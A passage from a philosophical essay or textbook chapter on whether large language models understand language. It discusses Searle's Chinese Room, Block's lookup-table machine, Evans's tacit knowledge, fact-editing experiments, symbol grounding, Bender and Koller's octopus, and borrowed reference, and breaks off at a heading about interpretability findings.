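Suppose we replace the man's rulebook with the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. His instructions are now to look up numbers, multiply them and add them, with almost nothing about individual characters. Each of the 405 billion weights takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so at one operation a second he would need about 26,000 years to produce one token. Dennett thought such slowness matters to whether a system is intelligent, while Searle would say it's still the same program.

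Searle had already considered networks in his 1990 article, where he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and who each play the part of a unit in a network. None of them understands Chinese. He also noted that one person working alone can do any calculation that many people can do in parallel. The Churchlands thought that networks escape the argument because they transform patterns of activity instead of following rules about structured symbols. Searle seems right that the argument applies to networks, at least for language models, because anyone with enough time and paper could work through a transformer's calculations, and that makes it a formal program in his sense.

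The gym itself is less convincing. The Churchlands observed that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. They also calculated that a gym modelled on a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths, and they expected that such a gym would think if someone did assemble it. Copeland finds a logical mistake in Searle's inference that the network doesn't understand Chinese because the man simulating it doesn't. Searle himself insists that a simulation can lack what the real thing has, so the network could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as real storms are wet although simulated ones are dry.

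Learned weights matter more to Searle's claim that a computer's meaning comes from people. Schank's programmers knew what a restaurant was and wrote the script accordingly. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of Llama's weights. Searle could still trace the meaning of Llama's output to its readers, or to the people who wrote its training text. But if researchers found that some internal state tracked whether the customer had eaten, they would be discovering what the state does, not choosing how to read it the way Searle could choose to treat the characters as chess moves.

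Some philosophers also think that learning can give a state its meaning. Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, but he thought this was because of their history. On his account, a state represents something because natural selection or learning gave it that job. The states of a trained network might therefore have meaning where those of a hand-written program would not. Learning from data would then count in a model's favor, though critics usually treat it as a weakness. Dretske could still object that a language model has learned from sentences about hamburgers without any contact with hamburgers.

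Searle's argument applies equally to a system that learns, because the man could do the training too. If he adjusted the weights by hand for a very long time, they would eventually produce fluent Chinese, but he still would not understand the language. So anyone who thinks that learning makes a difference has to reject the inference from the man's lack of understanding to the system's, as the systems reply does.

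### The argument after ChatGPT

In 2001, the engineer Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because a program that conversed like a native speaker was science fiction. That objection is out of date, but philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about the argument. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write, and Searle's room is the classic argument that they don't.

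Those who think language models undermine the argument usually point to what the models can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a model diagnoses diseases better than doctors and answers questions better than teachers, it sounds like sour grapes to add that it understands nothing. On this view, if no test could reveal the missing understanding, then "real" understanding makes no difference to anything we use language for. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder takes a middle position, that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that people understand quantum mechanics. We can use its equations without deeply understanding why they are as they are.

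Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so better answers from language models can't refute him. They make his conclusion harder to accept, though, because it now applies to systems people consult every day and not just to an imaginary room.

Others think that language models are real-life Chinese Rooms. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes two recent thought experiments, the octopus test and the National Library of Thailand, as reformulations of Searle's. In both, a learner has a language's written or transmitted signals but nothing that connects them to the world. These thought experiments count against learning from text alone, so they might not apply to a robot with a camera. Searle's argument applies to any program, including the robot's, and he would have raised it even if the programmers had firsthand experience of the things the program was about.

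Some people also cite the models' own statements as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words, but later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The entry treats the inconsistency as a sign that such systems still fall short. These answers are weak evidence either way, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves and the training text includes many discussions of Searle.

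In 2002 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt offered what may be the most useful response to Searle for today's models. They accepted that he had refuted the claim that any program that passes for a Chinese speaker must understand Chinese, but denied that he had refuted the weaker claim that some programs understand by the ordinary standards we apply to people. To decide whether a particular program does, they said, we need a testable definition of "understand" and have to look at how the program works. Searle tells us only that the rulebook matches shapes with shapes and gives good answers, which could describe either a list of stored replies or a detailed model of who ate what in a story.

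## Functionalism and the lookup-table objection

Searle thinks neither a list of stored replies nor a detailed model of a story amounts to understanding, but functionalists think the difference between the two could matter a great deal. They define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other states.

### The states of a ticket machine

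Suppose a machine sells bus tickets for €2 and takes only €1 and €2 coins. It needs two internal states, A and B.

| Current state | Someone inserts €1 | Someone inserts €2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No ticket; goes to B | Ticket; stays in A |
| B | Ticket; goes to A | Ticket and €1 change; goes to A |

State B is whatever serves as a record that someone has already paid one euro. The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of, so B could be the position of a lever or a charge in a chip. If a clerk in a kiosk did the same job, B could be something he remembers.

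Functionalists say the same about mental states, although their roles are much more complicated. For example, the belief that it is raining usually comes from seeing or hearing rain, and leads people to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas help.

Behaviourists also ignore what a system is made of, but they identify mental states with dispositions to behave in certain ways. As Block and Fodor note, behaviourism is generally a claim about what mental words mean. On a simple version, wanting an ice cream just means being disposed to take one when somebody offers it. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected that what a person is disposed to do also depends on his other beliefs and desires. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take it if he believes it contains axle grease, or if he doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. Functionalists can include those beliefs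 and desires in their definition, just as the table defines A partly by how it leads to B.

A functionalist can therefore accept that machines might understand and still deny that a particular machine does. Suppose two programs are told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out, and both answer that he didn't eat it. In the first, reading that he stormed out changes an internal state, which then affects its answers about whether he ate, whether he is still hungry and whether he will come back. The second has a stored answer to each question. Only the first has anything like a belief about the man, and a functionalist might say that even it has too few such states to understand the story.

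### The nation of China

In 1978 Ned Block described a case that many people find hard to reconcile with functionalism. In it, everyone in China gets a two-way radio and does the job of one nerve cell, signalling to other people according to instructions. Some people receive radio signals from the eyes of an artificial body, and others send signals that move its limbs. Functionalism implies that if the whole system worked the way a person's brain does, it would have that person's mental states. Block thought it absurd that the system could feel pain, for example.

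Some functionalists, including Daniel Dennett, accept that the nation would have a mind. They can argue, as defenders of the systems reply do about Searle's room, that a whole may have a mental state that none of its parts has. William Lycan offered an explanation of why the idea seems absurd. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about and nothing that looked like an experience.

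Block conceded that Lycan's example changes people's intuitions, but replied with a version in which one little man runs the whole system, so that there is no crowd to distract us. He also warned that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. The nation of China example is mainly a problem for functionalist accounts of consciousness, and less of one for functionalist accounts of thought. Block himself holds that some systems run by little people would be intelligent.

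A riskier way to defend functionalism is to claim that what happens inside someone's head matters to whether they are intelligent only if it affects what they do or would do. On this view, if your best friend turned out to have little people in his head, that alone would be no reason to conclude that he was unintelligent. Block later argued that this claim is false.

### A reply for every conversation

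Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, Block replaces the test with a better behavioural definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

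He then described a machine that meets the definition. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In his example, a team of programmers, with as much time as they need, writes out every such conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

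The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might say during the hour, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, passing a behavioural test of a fixed length cannot guarantee intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar objection to Turing's test in 1956, pointing out that a machine with a large enough table of replies could pass it.

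Block answered the objection that every program owes its replies to its programmers. If his machine makes a clever pun, he said, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation, whereas a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems could come up with one itself. But he thought his machine was unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because programmers wrote its replies. It would be just as unintelligent if the same tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident. A language model whose training had somehow filled in such a table would be unintelligent for the same reason, even though nobody had written the entries.

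Block allowed that an intelligent machine could work differently from us. He imagined that we trade with Martians and enjoy their films for years before psychologists discover that their minds work very differently from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument requires only that one kind of process isn't good enough for intelligence, and he admitted that he couldn't say much about what makes a process good enough.

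Another objection is that the machine has no replies left once the hour is over. Block pointed out that the programmers could write longer conversations, and that no human could pass a test lasting 500 years either. A critic could respond that only death, boredom and limited memory stop us, and that without them we could continue using the same ways of thinking. Block agreed that people probably differ from his machine in this way, but the difference concerns the mechanisms behind the replies, which behaviourists wanted to leave out.

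Functionalists can agree with Block that the lookup table lacks intelligence, and they can explain why. If you tell a friend that your sister is a vegetarian, your friend acquires a belief that can affect her later remarks about dinner, restaurants and leather shoes. Block's machine has no such state. It keeps track of its place in the stored conversations, and every later reply is a separate entry that the programmers wrote to fit the conversation so far. The argument therefore defeats behaviourism and the defence of functionalism that relied on behaviour alone, but not functionalism itself.

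Functionalists may disagree with Block about another of his machines, which works out what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It can hold a longer conversation without storing more replies. Block suspected that it would only calculate what a thinking person would do, without thinking itself, though he admitted he hadn't fully argued for this. A functionalist could reply that a detailed enough calculation might contain states that affect one another just as your beliefs and desires do.

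### Why a language model can't be a table

Block's machine would have to be absurdly large. He assumed that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. This gives

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the machine isn't a serious hypothesis about how any real system works.

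We can do a similar calculation for language models. Assume a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a realistic round number, and count the possible strings of 100 tokens, which is about the length of a short paragraph:

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}.$$

A large model might have a trillion ($10^{12}$) weights. Even if each weight could store a whole string, the model could store only one in every $10^{458}$ strings.

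Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but even if only two of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each point, there would still be $2^{100}$ sensible strings, or about $10^{30}$, which is a billion billion for every weight. A table could save space by storing shared openings only once, but as Block said of his own machine, such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

A language model must therefore use the same weights to process many different texts. Millière and Buckner also conclude that language models aren't literally machines of Block's kind, because they can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that was not in their training data.

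However, a system can reuse its parts without being intelligent. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. One rule covered every sentence that contained the word "father", including sentences nobody had ever written. Block suggested that a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a set of tricks like these might do as well as most people in a long test, since people also misread questions and stop paying attention.

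Training can produce similar tricks that no programmer wrote. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that correctly labelled photographs of horses because every horse photograph in its training collection had a watermark. The network could label a photograph from the same collection that it had never stored, but it would have failed without the watermark.

The arithmetic rules out a literal table, but a trillion weights could still hold a great many shallow shortcuts. According to Millière and Buckner, the more sophisticated sceptics claim that models succeed by interpolating between familiar examples, not by repeating stored text, and fail when a case differs too much from those examples. To decide whether this is true of a particular ability, we need to know how many separate things the model has learned and how they combine.

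### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans invented a tiny language that makes this question easier to think about. It has ten names ("a", "b" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G" and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John, "b" refers to Harry, "F" means bald and "G" means happy, then "Fa" means that John is bald and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

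Someone could master this 100-sentence language in two ways. Tom has 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. He takes "Fa" to mean that John is bald, but the disposition responsible for this plays no part in how he understands "Ga". Uma has twenty dispositions, one for each name and each predicate, and she combines them to understand a sentence. Both understand every sentence correctly, so we can't tell them apart by asking them what the sentences mean.

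Philosophers of language ask a similar question about ordinary speakers. A theory of meaning for Evans's language could list the meanings of all 100 sentences or derive them as theorems from axioms about the names and predicates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a debate about whether speakers know only the theorems of such a theory or its axioms as well. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there was any way to choose between sets of rules that all fit what people say if speakers can't state the rules they use.

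Evans thought there was. As Wright (1986) explains his view in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, the axioms describe a speaker's dispositions, and the right theory depends on the causal structure of the underlying physical states. Uma has a single state that helps produce her understanding of all ten sentences containing "a", while Tom has ten unrelated states. This difference would show up when they learned the language, lost part of it or changed their minds about it.

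Suppose Uma and Tom have each learned only ten sentences, and each name and each predicate occurs in one of those sentences. If Uma can tell which part of a sentence is the name, she can work out the other ninety without further lessons, while Tom still has to learn them.

If a small stroke destroys Uma's disposition for "a", she will stop understanding all ten sentences about John. If it destroys one of Tom's dispositions, he will stop understanding only one sentence. He might no longer understand "Fa", for example, but still understand "Ga" and "Fb".

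Finally, suppose they both learned the language from a faulty phrase book, and "a" really refers to John's brother Jack. Someone corrects them about "Fa". Uma now takes all ten sentences with "a" to be about Jack. Tom changes his mind only about "Fa" and still thinks "Ga" is about John. He could correct the other nine by noticing that they contain the same name, but then he would have started using the sentences' structure, as Uma does.

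These patterns are evidence, but not proof, of how a speaker's abilities are organised. For example, Tom might lose ten sentences together because his brain happens to store them close to one another. Abilities can also be organised in more than two ways. Uma might have a separate disposition for combining names with predicates, which would give her twenty-one dispositions. If she lost only that one, she might still know who John is and what "bald" means, but not understand any sentence. Another speaker might combine nine of the names freely with predicates but have separately memorised the ten sentences containing the tenth name. A mixture like this seems more likely in a language model than either extreme.

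### Tacit knowledge in language models

Philosophers sometimes say that Uma has tacit knowledge of what "a" refers to. She may be unable to state the rule she uses, but something inside her operates as the rule describes. Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a set of conditions for tacit knowledge, and Budding argues that some language models meet a modified version of those conditions.

Tacit knowledge in this sense lies between having a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A database has a rule explicitly if it contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up when someone asks. A system conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, however it produces them. Tom and Uma both conform to the rule that "a" refers to John (ignoring the faulty phrase book), but only Uma has tacit knowledge of it.

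Budding illustrates Davies's conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. *Semantic description.* We must be able to describe the network's inputs and outputs by what they mean. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower are about the Eiffel Tower, at least for the people who read them.
2. *Causal systematicity.* Where several inputs lead to their outputs according to the same semantic pattern, a single part of the network must help produce all those outputs. Davies calls such a part a causal common factor. For example, one common factor would lead from every question about where the Eiffel Tower is to "Paris", and another would lead from questions about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
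3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that belong together must share some physical property that brings the common factor into play.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts, as a transformer does with "bat". Budding replies that an identical property isn't necessary. In a language model, words and phrases with similar meanings have similar vectors, and this may be enough to send them through the same part of the network. That seems reasonable, since two copies of a key can differ slightly and still turn the same lock.

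Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a model meets the second condition. Budding's main evidence comes from work by Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a factual sentence, then restored the activity one piece at a time to see which pieces brought back the right answer. The most important pieces included the calculations that certain middle layers perform on each token's vector separately.

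They then changed the weights there so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change usually carried over to paraphrases, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. This looks like what happened when someone corrected Uma about "Fa". If the model had stored each sentence separately, as Tom does, we would expect the change to affect only that sentence.

Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others affected unrelated facts. When Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits in the places the first step had identified. The first step may therefore not show where the model stores a fact.

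An edit could also create a common factor that wasn't there before. Someone could get Tom to take all ten sentences with "a" to be about Jack by adding one new disposition that overrides the ten old ones, but this wouldn't show that he had understood them all in the same way beforehand. Better evidence would come from the other two differences between Tom and Uma. Researchers could disable a part of the network without adding anything and check whether it loses all its answers about the location of the Eiffel Tower together, while keeping those about the Brandenburg Gate. They could also teach a model a new fact in one sentence and see whether it can immediately use the fact in sentences with quite different wording. If several methods pointed to the same part, the case would be much stronger than any one of them could make it. (Researchers have since traced other mechanisms in larger models.)

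Even then, some philosophers would not call it knowledge, because knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is. Budding leaves this question open because she aims to explain what models do. A functionalist can treat knowledge as a matter of degree. A state that only links the Eiffel Tower to the word "Paris" plays very little of the role that a belief plays in a person. The state would play more of that role if it also affected the model's answers about which country to fly to, which language to learn and whether the tower is within walking distance of the Louvre.

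A common factor can also be a shallow shortcut. Weizenbaum's program had one rule that affected its replies to every sentence containing "father", so disabling that rule would have changed them all. But the rule depended on the word, not its meaning. It would have treated a remark about Father Christmas as a remark about a parent, and it would have missed "the man who raised me". To show that a model has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, researchers therefore have to vary the words and the meaning separately. If they edit the model so that it places the tower in Rome, it should also place the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair in Rome, but it should still say that the half-size Eiffel Tower at a casino hotel is in Las Vegas.

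## Whether text alone can give words their meaning

A language model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and its half-size copy is in Las Vegas, however we word the question. Some critics would still say that the word "tower" means nothing to it. If the model learned only from text, it learned how "tower" relates to other words, and how those words relate to others, but nothing in its training connected any of them to an actual tower.

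### A Chinese dictionary for someone who knows no Chinese

The psychologist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. In his paper of that name (Harnad, 1990), he asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words you have to look up, so you never reach anything you understand.

Harnad thought that an adult might just manage to learn Chinese as a second language from text alone. People do decipher ancient scripts, but they already speak a language and know what sort of thing people write about. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he compared a computer that only handles symbols to that person.

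A toy dictionary shows what such a learner is missing:

- hot: not cold
- cold: not hot
- lukewarm: between hot and cold

If you already know what "hot", "not" and "between" mean, these definitions teach you the other two words. But if you know only "not" and "between", you can't tell which word means hot and which means cold, because swapping "hot" and "cold" throughout would leave the dictionary with the same definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) similarly argues that circular definitions in real dictionaries do no harm if the reader already understands enough of the defining words, and it examines how small that starting vocabulary could be.

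Harnad's solution was to ground some words in perception. To call something a horse, we need to detect the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" gets its meaning from its link to this ability. We can then learn other words from definitions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and young animals can learn "foal" from "young horse".

Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn these features, and he did not count them as symbol systems. His problem is therefore narrower than Searle's, as Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). But a network trained only on text gets no sensory input from horses, so it seems to face the same problem with vectors instead of symbols.

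### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. Form is anything we can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, which are the things people use language to get across, then meaning is a set of pairs:

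$$M \subseteq E \times I.$$

To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that more text won't help a model understand them.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It learns to predict B's replies and notices which words occur in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

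The octopus can pass for B while A only wants to chat about her day, because any coherent reply will do. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar things, so the octopus sends that. A may be satisfied, though only because she reads a meaning into the reply.

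Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus fails here because a useful answer requires connecting words to things and working out what someone could do with them. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller make a prediction about behaviour, which is that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough conversation test. But language models learned to give sensible advice about bears, such as to back away slowly, before developers began training them on images. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a model's training text includes a great deal of advice about bears.

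Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that models have a lot of text to learn from. They answered that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This overlooks that the octopus could reuse the same parts to process new messages, as language models must. Bender and Koller can still say that the advice means nothing to the model, but then the bear example no longer supports their argument.

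In 2021 Bender and several colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their claim, a model joins linguistic forms according to probabilistic patterns, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, but the program uses chance only when it draws a word, so the phrase adds little to the argument about the octopus. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

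### What a blind greengrocer knows about green

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. They deny that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, but we have learned what these words mean. On this view, as on Brandom's account of inferential roles, text could supply much of what a model needs.

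Imagine a greengrocer, Nora, who has been blind from birth. She knows that ripe tomatoes are usually red and unripe ones green, that orange is more like red than like green, and that nothing is red and green all over. When her supplier tells her that a crate of tomatoes is green, she puts it aside for a week and warns a customer who wants to make a salad. It would be absurd for the customer to reply that Nora doesn't know what "green" means.

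Even so, Nora can't pick out the green tomatoes by looking, and she has never seen green. A sighted person's grasp of the word includes knowing how colours relate to one another, being able to recognise green things, and having the experience of seeing them. Nora has the first, which she learned from what other people said.

Language models can learn a surprising amount about what words mean from text alone. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that they use the principle, from 1950s linguistics, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The principle is rough, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that matches how people perceive colours.

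The best objection to Piantadosi and Hill is that relations alone don't determine what a word refers to. More text makes it harder to swap the meanings of "hot" and "cold", because we would also have to swap "fire" with "ice" and "melt" with "freeze". But someone could reinterpret all the words together, and a learner who knows only how the words are related couldn't say what was wrong with the new interpretation.

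An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) suggests that a learner who already has the relations between words may need only a few examples to work out what the words refer to. They gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small grid world written out as text. The model could then use direction words that weren't in the examples. This still worked when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. GPT-3 had apparently already learned how the directions were related and used the examples to match each word to a direction in the grid. The grid was also text, though, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 could have identified north in the physical world.

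The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, extend the objection to "and", the sort of word most likely to get its meaning from rules. Two rules seem to capture its meaning. We can infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and we can infer either part from "A and B". But an AND gate in an electrical panel follows the same pattern without meaning anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means what ours does only if the sentences it joins already have meaning. That seems right, but then whether a model's "and" has that meaning depends on whether all its other words have meaning.

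Nora has never seen a tomato, but she has held, smelled and eaten plenty of them, and she relies on that experience when people explain colours to her. Her case shows that someone can understand a word without perceiving what it refers to, but it leaves open whether someone could learn every word this way, which Harnad thought impossible.

### Borrowing a name from other people

Perhaps speakers don't need their own connection to what they talk about. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her maths teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. But her claim is still about Peano, because she got his name from people who used it for him.

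Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used a similar example in 2024 to argue that language models can refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote their main point, that models receive "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". The octopus's messages also had such a history, so on this view its word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though it had never seen one.

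Saul Kripke, who helped develop this account of names, added that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as the people they got it from did. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am not talking about the emperor when I call the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, because most speakers couldn't describe it. They admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

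A more serious objection is that borrowed reference requires hardly any understanding. Lucy knows almost nothing about Peano. If Lucy wrote her claim in a note and the teacher photocopied it, the copy would be about Peano too, but the photocopier wouldn't understand it. Mandelkern and Linzen may be right about what a model's words refer to, but that doesn't show that the model understands them. Lucy also borrowed only one name and already understood the rest of her sentence, whereas a model trained on text alone would have to borrow every word at once.

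### What a state inside the model is for

Mollo and Millière look for grounding in what training does to a model's internal states. Like Dretske, they hold that training can give a state the function of tracking something in the world. Suppose a network gets better at predicting recipes because one of its states becomes active when a dish has just come out of the oven. That state's function would be to track whether the dish is hot, and this would connect the state to heat.

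But pretraining rewards a model for predicting words, so the state might serve only to track which words people use about dishes that have just come out of the oven. In text, those words and such dishes nearly always go together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a related objection to the comparison with photocopiers. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its text also had the same statistics as English text, training on it would produce the same weights. They conclude that models respond to the statistics of text, not its meaning.

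This shows that the weights alone don't determine what a model's states mean. But people who think that meaning depends on history already accept this, as Dennett did when he imagined moving his drinks machine to Panama. English\* is also harder to imagine than it sounds. People write "the soup is too hot to eat" partly because soup is sometimes too hot to eat. Another community could produce the same text only if the things it wrote about behaved very much like soup.

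The view is more convincing about training that rewards correct answers, since that training could preserve a state because it tracks whether a program works, regardless of how people usually write programs. Schüle doubts that adjusting a model's answers after pretraining changes much about its grasp of meaning, because he thinks such adjustment mainly controls the output. He cites Mollo and Millière for the opposite view.

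The philosopher Lisa Titus argues that the statistics of word occurrence can't explain semantic understanding, however good the resulting text is. Word statistics reflect what words mean, because writers choose words for their meanings. But if the statistics are enough to explain why a model writes a sensible sentence, we don't need to suppose that it also grasps the meanings.

Titus's argument is a good reason not to infer understanding from fluent text. As an argument that models can't understand, it has the same weakness as Lewis's claim that a full physical explanation of a belief leaves no room for reasons. Word statistics explain how training produced the model's weights, but those weights might now track whether a dish is hot. In that case, both the statistics and the state that tracks heat would help explain the model's answer. We have to look inside the model to find out whether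 it has such a state.

### What a model means by "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument:

1. A word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have them.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

They support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the baseball bat. But most of us would say her statement was false, because she meant the animal. To mean the animal, she doesn't need to have thought about her intention. She only needs to have a concept of the animal that led her to say "bat".

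The case for the second premise is that models process tokens, which often don't match units of meaning, and learn only how tokens are distributed. The same kind of network can also learn from protein structures or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing available to the network indicates which kind of data it is processing. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

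That last claim is true only of the vector a transformer starts with, since later layers adjust it to fit the rest of the passage. If a state that stands for the animal leads the model to write "bat", the model seems to have what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They would deny that anything makes this a state about animals rather than a pattern in text. But that objection is the grounding problem again, so their argument gives no separate reason to think that models mean nothing.

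They also explain why the outputs seem meaningful. If an ant crawling in the sand happened to leave a trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", Sita would read it as a sentence, although the ant hadn't said anything. They think we treat a model's output the same way and often learn something true by doing so. The comparison leaves out an important difference. Unlike the ant's trail, a model's answer would change if Sita asked about the door instead of the window.

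Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reach a much more favourable conclusion, mainly because they ask about a model's internal states and not its text. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation:

- The states carry information about the world.
- They help cause what the system does.
- They take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning.
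- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They result from a process of selection, such as training.

They argue that language models meet all five. For example, the work on colour words supports the fourth condition.

Carrying information isn't enough for representation, since smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it. A state that met all five conditions would be a much better candidate, but it might still be unclear whether it represented bats or only how people write about bats, especially in a model that had only received text. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs, desires and intentions, which require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. Someone could therefore accept their case for representations and still doubt that a model intends anything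 by "bat".

### Pictures, programs and thermometers

Developers now train leading systems on images as well as text, and many can also run programs and use other software. Bender and Koller didn't direct their argument at such systems. They accepted that a model could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflect what people use the words to communicate. One of their tests was to show a model a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. They admitted that this would be an unfair test for a model trained only on text. Systems trained on images can often answer such questions.

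A model trained on images can pick out the green tomatoes in a photograph, which Nora can't do. Harnad proposed a similar network, which learns to detect a thing's features and connects them to its name. This ability doesn't show that the model experiences green. Searle would add that signals from a camera are "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts his answer to the robot reply. But he would say this of any program, so his objection isn't specific to models that learn from text.

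Bender and Koller define the meaning of a program as the function that takes each input to the right output. They argue that a model trained only on source code can't learn this meaning because it never runs a program. But by their own definition, a model could learn what programs mean if it is also trained with reinforcement learning that runs its programs and checks the results.

A model that uses a computer also gets feedback on its actions, such as when it deletes a file and can no longer open it. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that this feedback weakens the argument about the octopus, but notes that most of the feedback reaches the model as text and that it changes the weights only if developers use it for further training. According to the textbook, no known study has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what its words refer to.

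The fact that feedback arrives as text may matter less than it seems. Suppose Nora buys a device that says the colour of whatever she holds it against. She can now sort her tomatoes by colour, although the device gives her only words. The words are useful because they depend on the colour of the tomato in her hand. A model that can choose which pan of soup to measure, and then reads "82°C" from a thermometer, has a similar connection to the soup. It still lacks Nora's other senses, so it can't feel the soup's heat.

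## What has been found inside trained networks

If a model reads that a pan of soup has just come off the stove and warns the user to let it cool, we can't tell from the warning whether the model has a state that tracks heat. But a researcher can search the network for such a state, change it, and see whether the warning disappears. Researchers have found states like this in several networks, along with many simple shortcuts, often in the same networks.

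### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

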